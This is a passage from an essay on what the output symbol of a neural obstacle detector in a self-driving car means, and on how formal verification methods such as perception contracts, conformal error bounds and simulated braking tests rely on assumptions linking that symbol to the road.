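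It is also unclear how much a specification can achieve without suitable training. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank replies that its programmers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same initial program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation. The bank's answer appeals to how the programmers trained the network as well as to what they called its output. But if training helps to fix the meaning, a badly trained detector is a problem. The network with swapped labels at least responds to the road. As a detector's outputs become more random, at some point it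 stops being even a bad obstacle detector, and it is hard to say where that point is.

A specification also doesn't make the detector more accurate. It sets the standard by which the 320 firings at shadows and bags are errors, but the network would fire at the same things without it. Dennett notes that the owners of coin machines would pay for better testers if slugs became common, and would otherwise sensibly accept a few losses. If the carmaker instead redefined the symbol to cover shadows and bags, the car would still brake for them.

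### Features that nobody named

There is usually no specification of what the values inside a network mean. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) contrast trained networks with SHRDLU, a 1968 program that followed typed instructions to move virtual blocks. Its programmer decided by hand what symbols such as "red" and "block" corresponded to in the virtual world, but nobody does this for the internal values of a trained network. When Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of the bank's network and asks what its output of 13,483 means, the bank tells her that the number means nothing by itself.

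Suppose one of the detector's internal values rises whenever there is a dark edge low in the image, and also rises at a freshly painted line. The makers never assigned this value a function, so we cannot use their intentions to decide whether its response to the line is an error. If a researcher later names the value "contact_shadow", the name alone does not give it that meaning, because researchers can discover that they have misnamed a feature.

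Experiments can show what such a value carries information about and whether the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to work out from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Researchers can also edit the activity that a probe relies on. If the network's next move changes as expected, that is evidence that the network uses that activity.

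For the remaining 1.7%, however, either the probe misread the network or the network was wrong about the board. To tell which, we need a standard of error for the network's internal activity, and no designer has supplied one.

### What the braking is for

A standard might instead come from how the rest of the system uses a state. Papineau argues in *Teleosemantics* that representations are states whose biological function is to guide behaviour in ways that suit certain conditions, and that they are true when those conditions obtain. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have different alarm calls for leopards and eagles, and each call guides behaviour that suits the presence of that predator. A car has no biological functions, but the idea is easy to adapt. The symbol makes the car brake, so it means whatever condition makes braking succeed.

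The theory gives good results for the detector in the worked example. The content includes holes in the road but not shadows, however often shadows set off the detector, because braking for a shadow achieves nothing. The theory also favours the obstacle over its image, since the car gains nothing by stopping for an image. It distinguishes the braking car from the headlight car without relying on the two companies' specifications.

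Dretske also used behaviour to argue that a symbol means the distant object. Richardson reports Dretske's example of bacteria whose tiny internal magnets make them swim towards magnetic north. In northern oceans this takes them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. It is unclear whether their internal state represents magnetic north or the dangerous water. If a bacterium also had a light sensor that triggered the same escape, neither the magnetic field nor the light would be necessary for the escape, and Dretske concluded that the state would then represent the dangerous water. Similarly, if a camera and a radar can both set "obstacle_ahead", the symbol would mean the obstacle and not the image or the echo.

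A critic can reply that the symbol means "image or echo". Dretske answered that an animal that can learn keeps adding new stimuli to such a list while the meaning stays the same, so the list cannot be the meaning. This answer doesn't work for a car with frozen weights and a fixed set of sensors, because its list never changes. The answer also doesn't rule out the meaning "obstacle or shadow", which could stay the same however many sensors were added.

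The main difficulty for a theory based on success is that successful braking depends on more than whether an obstacle is ahead. On an icy road, the car may slide into a crate that it detected correctly. If the detector's firing means whatever must be true for braking to succeed, it means that an obstacle is ahead, the road is dry enough and the brakes work, so the firing at the crate would be false. One can avoid this by assuming that the brakes and the road surface are as they should be, and asking what else must be true for braking to succeed. But for a car, the designers again have to specify how the brakes and road surface should be.

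Another difficulty is that several programs may read the same symbol. Suppose a car uses "obstacle_ahead" both to brake and to turn on its headlights. If the detector fires at a shadow, braking is a failure but turning on the headlights is a success. A defender could reasonably say that the symbol has a different content for each program, but then it can be true or false only relative to a program.

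### Departures from an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base a standard of error on the algorithm a network carries out. In their main example, the task is to judge whether two pairs of items are alike, in that the items match in both pairs or in neither. A simple algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. A network implements this algorithm if researchers can map parts of the network to the algorithm's steps so that changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

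Suppose a network follows the algorithm almost perfectly, but two different faces put it into the state it normally enters when the faces match, and it gives the wrong answer. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network misrepresents the faces as matching. They also point out that a slightly different algorithm, with this one exception built in, describes the network perfectly. By that algorithm the network has made no error, so the disjunction problem arises for algorithms too.

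The same thing happens with the worked detector. The next table shows how often its output agrees with four possible rules for when to fire:

| Fire if and only if the thing ahead is | Encounters that fit the rule | Departures |
|---|---:|---:|
| An obstacle | 9,630 | 370 |
| An obstacle or a bag | 9,670 | 330 |
| An obstacle, a shadow or a bag | 9,070 | 930 |
| One of the 1,270 things that set it off | 10,000 | 0 |

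As with the Pearson correlation, "obstacle or bag" fits slightly better than "obstacle", but a mere list of what the detector did fits best. Agreement with a rule is also much weaker evidence than matching internal steps, which Geiger and colleagues require.

They suggest several reasons to prefer an algorithm that fits less well. The larger system may correct the network when it departs from the algorithm, which makes the algorithm an ideal that the network moves towards. A simpler algorithm may also better predict what the network will do with new inputs. The list of 1,270 things gives no prediction for the next encounter.

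However, simplicity and prediction may not favour "obstacle". If the network relies on a shortcut, "fire at a dark edge" is simple and predicts its behaviour on new roads better than "fire at an obstacle" does. Firing at a shadow would then follow the algorithm, so it would not be an error. Correction supports "obstacle" more reliably, because engineers who retrain the network on its false alarms move it towards obstacles and away from dark edges. But the standard still comes from the engineers, who retrain it because they want it to detect obstacles.

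Geiger and colleagues also assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask only about the steps in between. In the whole car, "obstacle_ahead" is one of these steps, since it lies between the camera and the brakes, but we would still need to know what the pixel values represent. Researchers must also limit how they match parts of the network to steps of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that every network implements every algorithm if there are no such limits and some mild assumptions hold. Someone could then decide whether a network counts as being in error by choosing which algorithm to judge it by.

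### Horses, cows and bad predictions

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, have begun to discuss the same problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* is an online dialogue between John and Steve. John observes that most interpretability methods look for a pattern of activity that occurs if and only if, say, a horse is involved. But if the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, the pattern that represents horses also occurs with some cows. A researcher may then conclude that the pattern has a mixed meaning, when the network has made a mistake.

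As a remedy, Steve proposes asking what the pattern is for. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why creatures with hearts survived. A heart that stops has failed at its function. John applies this to machine learning and says researchers should look at what training selected a pattern to do, as well as what it does now. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that training language models is enough like natural selection to satisfy theories of this kind.

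Selection during training would give unnamed internal features a standard of error, which a specification cannot. But it works less well for the detector than for the heart, because the heart's thumping did not help any animal survive, whereas responding to dark edges did help the network match its labels. If every obstacle in the training pictures had a dark edge, training selected for responses to both. One reader raises a related objection about mistaking cows for horses. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never discouraged the mistaken response to such cows. The reader suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the response is a malfunction if a friend's correction later removes it.

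A detector's firing at a shadow would then be false if a later update stopped such firings, so its truth would depend on whether the company stayed in business long enough to release the update. An update can also remove good responses. If a carmaker retrained the detector to make its system less sensitive at high speeds, some of the detector's earlier firings at real obstacles would turn out to have been malfunctions.

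Another reader rejects the appeal to function and says the error is a bad prediction. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when a torch lights it up, and is wrong. But someone who thinks brown fur and black and white patches are equally likely has made no mistake, and "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe that person's concept.

The detector in the worked example makes no predictions of this sort, but the software that reads its output might. Suppose the software predicts a radar echo from anything that sets off the camera. A shadow returns no echo, so the prediction fails, and the car's own sensors reveal the error without anyone consulting a specification. If the software instead assigned an echo a probability of 0.75, the share of firings caused by obstacles, its predictions would be right on average and a single shadow would not show that it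 was mistaken. On this standard, whether the symbol means "obstacle" depends on the probability the software assigns to an echo. The standard also implies that the symbol could never be false in a car that brakes at every firing and predicts nothing.

Other replies suggest that when a feature seems wrong, the tool that found it may be at fault, as with the Othello probes. Or a later part of the network may correct the mistake, so a network with an imperfect horse detector can still be good at recognising horses. One reader doubts that safety researchers need a standard of error at all, because they mainly want to know what a network will do. For that, they need to know that some shadows make the car brake, but not whether the symbol is false when they do.

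## What a proof about the symbol guarantees about the road

A carmaker that has proved something about the symbol "obstacle_ahead" usually wants to make a claim about the road, and for that it has to know what the symbol means. An engineer may be able to predict what the car will do without knowing this.

### From the variable to the road

Suppose the carmaker has proved two properties of its braking software. Coverage, □(obstacle_ahead → brake), means that the car brakes whenever the variable is 1. Restraint, □(brake → obstacle_ahead), means that the car brakes only when the variable is 1. Both hold in the earlier two-state model, where the software copies the variable's value to the brake.

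Neither property is about the road, so we need a bridge assumption to draw a conclusion about the road. We need a different half of that assumption for each property. In the table below, C stands for the symbol's content, such as "an obstacle is ahead".

| | What the verifier proves | Bridge assumption | Conclusion about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | If the variable is 1, the car brakes | No misses: if C holds, the variable is 1 | If C holds, the car brakes |
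| Restraint | The car brakes only if the variable is 1 | No false reports: the variable is 1 only if C holds | The car brakes only if C holds |

Both inferences are valid, so if the proof is correct and the conclusion is false, the bridge assumption must be false. If C is "an obstacle is ahead", the firing at the tree's shadow refuted the conclusion that the car brakes only for obstacles. It did not affect the conclusion that the car brakes for every obstacle, which depends only on the detector never missing one.

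A real system can have perfect coverage in a test and still show poor restraint. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system that braked in all 33 sessions in which testers staged a threat, but also in all 3 sessions with no threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate how often the system brakes without a threat.

### Wider and narrower meanings

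The following comparison keeps the proof the same and changes only C, to show what happens to the two conclusions. It comes from elementary logic and the worked detector's table, not from any of the works discussed here.

Every obstacle is also "an obstacle, a shadow or a bag". If the car brakes for everything in that wider class, it follows that it brakes for every obstacle:

(obstacle, shadow or bag → brake) entails (obstacle → brake).

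The reverse does not follow, since a car that brakes for every obstacle might ignore shadows. So even if "obstacle_ahead" has the disjunctive meaning Fodor warns of, the coverage conclusion still implies that the car brakes for every obstacle. It also implies that the car brakes for every shadow and bag, which is more than anyone wants.

For restraint, the entailment runs the other way:

(brake → obstacle) entails (brake → obstacle, shadow or bag).

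If a carmaker can conclude only that its car brakes for "an obstacle, a shadow or a bag", it has not ruled out the phantom braking that drivers complain about, such as braking at tree shadows.

Narrowing the meaning has the opposite effects. Suppose the symbol means "obstacle in daylight", as it does on theories that choose the candidate with the highest firing rate. The restraint conclusion becomes stronger, because a car that brakes only for obstacles in daylight brakes only for obstacles. The coverage conclusion becomes weaker, because a car could brake for every obstacle in daylight and still drive into every obstacle at dusk.

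This makes a meaning that is too narrow more dangerous than one that is too wide, at least for a braking car, since failing to brake is usually worse than braking unnecessarily. A meaning that is too narrow is also hard to notice because the code, the variable's name and the proof stay the same, and the coverage conclusion still sounds like a statement about obstacles.

A carmaker that has good results only in daylight can avoid the danger by keeping "obstacle" as the symbol's meaning and stating daylight as an operating condition. For coverage, this is logically equivalent to putting daylight into the meaning, since "if an obstacle in daylight is ahead, the car brakes" is true exactly when "in daylight, if an obstacle is ahead, the car brakes" is. But a reader can see the limit in the second version. For restraint, the two are not equivalent. The worked detector's 160 firings at obstacles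 at dusk are false reports if the symbol means "obstacle in daylight", but they are outside the claim if daylight is an operating condition.

Some specifications combine both properties. The car that Badithela and colleagues describe must stop if and only if a pedestrian is present. Widening or narrowing the symbol's meaning in such a specification changes the conclusion but doesn't make it stronger. If a shadow is the only thing ahead, "brake if and only if there is an obstacle" forbids braking, while "brake if and only if there is an obstacle, a shadow or a bag" requires it.

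### Errors under each meaning

A strong conclusion is of little use if the bridge assumption it depends on is false, so we also need to count the detector's errors under each meaning.

In a verifier's model, "obstacle_ahead" is false in every state where the variable is 0, so the detector's silence counts as a claim that C does not hold. A miss, where C holds and the detector does not fire, is therefore an error, even though most theories of content do not count silence as a false report.

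| Meaning of the symbol | False reports | Misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obstacle | 320 | 50 |
| Obstacle or bag | 200 | 130 |
| Obstacle, shadow or bag | 0 | 930 |
| Obstacle in daylight | 480 | 10 |
| Obstacle-like image | 0 | 13 |
| Whatever makes this detector fire | 0 | 0 |

The full disjunction removes the false reports but adds 880 misses. The restraint conclusion is then true of all 10,000 encounters, though it rules out very little. The coverage conclusion is false 930 times. We therefore cannot use the entailment above to show that the car brakes for every obstacle, because an entailment guarantees a true conclusion only when the premise is true. The car fails to brake for 50 obstacles whatever the symbol means.

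If the symbol means "obstacle in daylight", a carmaker could report that the detector misses 1.25% of the things it is meant to detect, rather than 5%. The 40 obstacles it missed at dusk would no longer count as misses.

If the symbol means "obstacle-like image", the detector looks nearly perfect, with 13 errors in 10,000 encounters. But a proof about the symbol would then be about images, so its guarantee would not cover the 40 obstacles in the earlier example that produced no such image.

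Only "whatever makes this detector fire" removes both kinds of error, and it does so by definition, so the bridge assumption cannot fail. It follows that the car brakes when, and only when, something ahead makes the detector fire. The verifier had essentially proved this already, and it does not guarantee anything about obstacles.

So no useful meaning makes the whole bridge assumption true for the worked detector, and the same probably holds for any real camera detector. Verification researchers have responded by replacing the assumption with something weaker that they can test.

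### Perception contracts

One replacement is a perception contract, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe as a map M from each true state x of the system to a set of permitted outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in state x, the network's output is always in M(x), under any weather or lighting in an agreed range.
- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in M(x), the system stays within a set of safe states.

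Researchers can prove correctness by analysing the control program. They check conformance, the assumption that connects the symbol to the road, against recorded data because the network is too complex for a proof.

The worked example shows that conformance and correctness can conflict. If the contract permits only "yes" when an obstacle is ahead, correctness holds because the permitted output makes the car brake, but the detector does not conform because it outputs "no" for 50 obstacles. If the contract permits both outputs, the detector conforms, but correctness fails because the car does not brake after a "no".

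A moving car cannot check its own contract because it has no access to the true state x. Miao and colleagues instead work backwards from an output to the set of states that could have produced it, which they call the preimage. When the detector in the worked example fires, the preimage contains obstacles, shadows and bags. Dretske's theory gives the same disjunction, but here nobody has to treat it as the symbol's meaning. The controller brakes as if the most dangerous state in the preimage were the actual one.

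This would work poorly for a plain yes-or-no output, because the preimage of "no" also contains obstacles, and a car that always assumed the worst would never move. Miao and colleagues rule out such solutions by requiring the correction to interfere as little as possible. Their networks also estimate distances and lane positions, which give the controller more information than a yes or no. They tested the method on simulated cruise control in 45 scenarios where the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and journeys took 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the 12 failures came from violations of conformance, which would mean that the bridge assumption was false in those cases and the proof's guarantee did not apply.

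### Bounds on the error

Another approach is to estimate how wrong the network can be. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the usual method, in which researchers use data to find a bound on the perception error, then use formal reasoning to work out everything the system could do if the error stays within that bound.

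The bound often comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. With 99 past errors and a confidence level of 95%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. The next error will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 0.95, if it comes from the same source as the others, so that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, write the network's output as

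y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is what the network should report about the state x, and v is its error. They divide the possible states into regions and bound the error separately in each, because a network may be much less accurate in some states than in others. They tried this on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with a network that estimates the car's position from an image. Using 2,000 simulated runs, they calculated a range of states that would contain the car's true path with 95% confidence. The widest range measured 0.115 with seven regions, compared with 0.225 for an earlier method whose bounds varied with time instead.

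The simulator supplied the true positions and gave the controller the car's true speed. The guarantee covers further runs of the same kind. Waite and colleagues leave the extension from simulation to a deployed system for future work.

In this approach, g defines the symbol's content by specifying what the network should report, and someone has to choose g before anyone can measure the network's error. For a yes-or-no detector, g(x) is 1 if C holds and 0 otherwise, so the size of the error is either 0 or 1. With the same network and recordings, the error bound depends on what "obstacle_ahead" is taken to mean. If it means "obstacle", the detector in the worked example is wrong in 370 of 10,000 encounters, or 3.7%. The 95% bound for a single encounter is therefore 0, so the symbol is correct with a probability of at least 95%. If it means "obstacle, shadow or bag", the detector is wrong in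 9.3% of encounters and the bound is 1, the largest possible error, which is no restriction.

A bound of 0 doesn't rule out many missed obstacles, because most encounters are with clear road, where the detector is always right. A detector that missed 400 of the 1,000 obstacles and never fired at anything else would be wrong in only 4% of encounters, so it would have the same bound.

### Separate models for light and dark

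A single average can also hide differences between conditions. Badithela and colleagues showed how to turn a confusion matrix into a probabilistic model of the whole system and calculate the probability that the system meets its specification. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) build a separate model of this kind for each condition an expert identifies.

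One of Watson and colleagues' cases is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps a plane on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They calculated the worst-case probability that the plane would stray too far during two consecutive stretches of 20 time steps, given a good starting position. It was 0.030 if both stretches were bright and 0.551 if both were dark. A model that pooled the images gave 0.307, which overstates the risk in the bright case about tenfold and understates it in the dark case by almost half.

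They also prove that if the probability of failure in each stretch of a journey is at most ε, and each stretch leaves the system in a condition where this limit still applies, the probability of at least one failure in k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. By the same formula, if misses are independent, the probability that the detector in the worked example misses at least one of five obstacles is 0.06 in daylight and 0.67 at dusk. Using the pooled miss rate of 5% instead gives 0.23.

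Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, likewise look for the conditions in which a vision-based system can land an aircraft safely, and those, such as a low sun, that might make landing unsafe. Both methods limit the guarantee to named conditions. This is safer than restricting what the symbol means, because an operator who reads "daylight only" knows not to rely on the guarantee at dusk.

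### A simulated braking test

The braking study by Cleaveland and colleagues is the closest of these to the worked detector. Its specification requires the car to keep a minimum distance from the obstacle. After a detection, the car brakes lightly, fully or not at all, depending on its speed and distance.

The researchers estimate how likely a detection is at each distance in three steps.

1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example five metres wide.
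2. For each bin, they count how often the network detects the obstacle and calculate a confidence interval for the true probability. To be 95% confident in ten bins at once, they would need 99.5% confidence in each, since the probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.
3. They widen each interval, because the probability of a detection can change within a bin.

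The third step is necessary because an average may be wrong at both ends of a bin. Cleaveland and colleagues first used an artificial detector, with a probability of detection at x metres of

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

This is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.50 at 35, so no single figure is right for the whole bin. To decide how much to widen an interval, they fit a smooth curve to all the data and measure how much it changes across the bin. Here the change would be 0.12.

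A model checker then considers every detection probability within the intervals and finds the lowest and highest probability that the car meets its specification. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these limits, at the chosen confidence level. The proof assumes that the fitted curve does not understate how much detection varies within a bin. They report that this assumption largely held in their experiments, but they have not proved it in general.

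For a more realistic test, they used the driving simulator CARLA and the image network YOLO11, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. In 500 runs, a car approached the Prius at a steady 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away. This produced 181,000 data points, each pairing a true distance with the network's output. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second with its braking system on. It crashed in 330 of these runs, so the true probability of a crash was between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The new method predicted a range consistent with this result for every bin width they tried. An earlier method, which used the observed frequencies without confidence intervals, never gave a prediction consistent with it.

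The verification succeeded even though the braking system was terrible, since its purpose was to give a correct estimate of the danger.

The ground-truth distance for every image is exact because the CARLA simulator places the Prius on the road. On a real road, the distance would have to come from another sensor or a person, and either could be wrong. The Prius is also present in every image, so every firing counts as a detection of it. A network that responded only to the dark strip beneath the car could have produced the same data, so the experiment cannot show whether the output means "obstacle" or "dark strip". The result for the Prius holds either way, but a network that responds only to the strip could miss an obstacle without one.

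The model also makes the probability of a detection depend only on the current distance. But a network that misses an obstacle in one image may be more likely to miss it in the next, and ten misses in a row could cause a crash even though the same number scattered over time may be harmless. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists the difference between short and long gaps in detection as a critical issue.

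### The embedding gap and the gap to the road

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, discuss a gap that is easy to confuse with the bridge assumption. They divide a proof about a system with a neural network into three parts:

1. The system is safe if one of its components meets a requirement stated in human terms, such as metres.
2. Any network with a certain numerical property meets that requirement once software has converted its inputs and outputs.
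3. The actual network has the numerical property.

Proof assistants handle the first part well, and specialised network verifiers handle the third. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to prove the second. The language Vehicle helps to close this gap. An engineer writes the requirement once, and Vehicle translates it for the tools that train and verify the network and check the overall proof.

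Their example is a car in a cross-wind on a straight road 6 units wide. They prove that it never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. A small network steers the car using the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y. It has to satisfy

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25. The figure 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest permitted sensor error.

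The limit of 0.25 is a bridge assumption that appears in the theorem. Closing the embedding gap does not establish it. That gap is between metres and the network's inputs, and a computer can check the conversion formula, (x + 4)/8. No comparable formula converts an obstacle on a real road into pixels.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with another network trained to generate the pixels, then verifies the resulting system. This resolved over 80% of the possible states in a benchmark that nobody had previously solved. But the guarantee applies only to the system with the substitute network, and "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

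Two research agendas from 2026 treat this as a central problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call it the neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap. If a pedestrian is missing from a system's symbolic description of a scene, later reasoning can be formally correct about the description and still be wrong about the world. They want research on semantic fidelity, meaning how well content survives each step from physical scene to symbol to action. They propose that the interface between a network and the software that reads it should define what each symbol means and include the evidence for it, its uncertainty and the conditions in which it is reliable. A detector should be able to report "unknown". They expect testing to remain necessary where nobody can prove the link to the physical world.

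*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) explains why verifiers need such symbols. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too vague to formalise, while pixels and neural activations are precise but have no clear meaning. "obstacle_ahead" is useful because it lies between the two. In both agendas, engineers would stipulate what the symbols mean. The unsolved problem is to show that the network's outputs match that meaning.

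### Whether the meaning makes a difference

An engineer might object that the symbol's meaning makes no practical difference. The detector in the worked example fires at the same things whichever meaning we assign to its symbol, so changing the meaning will not prevent a crash. Cleaveland and colleagues calculated the probability of a collision from the frequency of detections at each distance, without needing a theory of what a detection means.

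Much of the objection is correct. Someone who knew how often the detector fires at every kind of thing, in every condition, could work out how the car would behave without assigning the symbol any content. The mistake is to confuse the detector's firing rates with its error rates. The firing rates are the same whatever the symbol means, but the detector makes 370 errors if the symbol means "obstacle" and 930 if it means "obstacle, shadow or bag".

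Engineers face the same choice when they define an error in a real test. According to *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, one driving benchmark counts a car as correctly detected only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70%, but requires only 50% for a pedestrian. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) counts a miss only if a collision would have happened and ideal braking could have avoided it. By that standard, its system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 cases where something crossed the car's path. It also braked in 799 of 71,497 cases with no collision and no need to brake. Under this definition, braking for an object that would have passed safely in front of the car is an error, even though there was an object ahead.

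The meaning also determines what a tester has to measure:

| Meaning of the symbol | Where to look for misses | Where to look for false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Obstacles in all conditions | Shadows, bags and clear road |
| Obstacle, shadow or bag | Obstacles, shadows and bags | Clear road |
| Obstacle in daylight | Obstacles in daylight | Everything else, including obstacles at dusk |

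If the symbol means "obstacle, shadow or bag", a test for false reports can leave out shadows, because firing at a shadow would never count as a false report. If it means "obstacle in daylight", a test for misses can leave out dusk, when the detector in the worked example makes 40 of its 50 misses. Cleaveland and colleagues always had an obstacle on the road, so their data could support a claim about coverage but not about restraint.

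The objection is strongest when a symbol with the wrong meaning still leads to the right action. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car whose symbol "red_light" activates for both red lights and pedestrians. The car should stop for either, so its decisions are correct and its training never exposes the problem. The paper calls this a reasoning shortcut and describes the resulting concept as having "unintended semantics".

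The mistake matters once other software uses the symbol. Suppose a new program keeps the car stationary after "red_light" until it detects a green light. The program works at junctions, and a verifier can prove that the car never moves off too early. But when a pedestrian crossing a country lane triggers "red_light", the car stops and waits for a green light that will never come. The engineers could have predicted this from the firing rates, but they did not check them because they took "red_light" to mean a red light.

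The objector could reply that engineers need only write down the condition they care about and measure how well the output matches it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks engineers must first choose between Dretske and Fodor, but content still matters because the condition they write down plays the part of C in the bridge assumption. Everyone contributing to the argument must also use the same condition. If annotators count plastic bags as obstacles, they will report that 200 of the 1,270 firings in the worked example, or 16%, are false. If the verification team does not count bags as obstacles but uses the annotators' figure, it will tell the public that 16% of the car's braking is unnecessary, when the correct figure is 25%.
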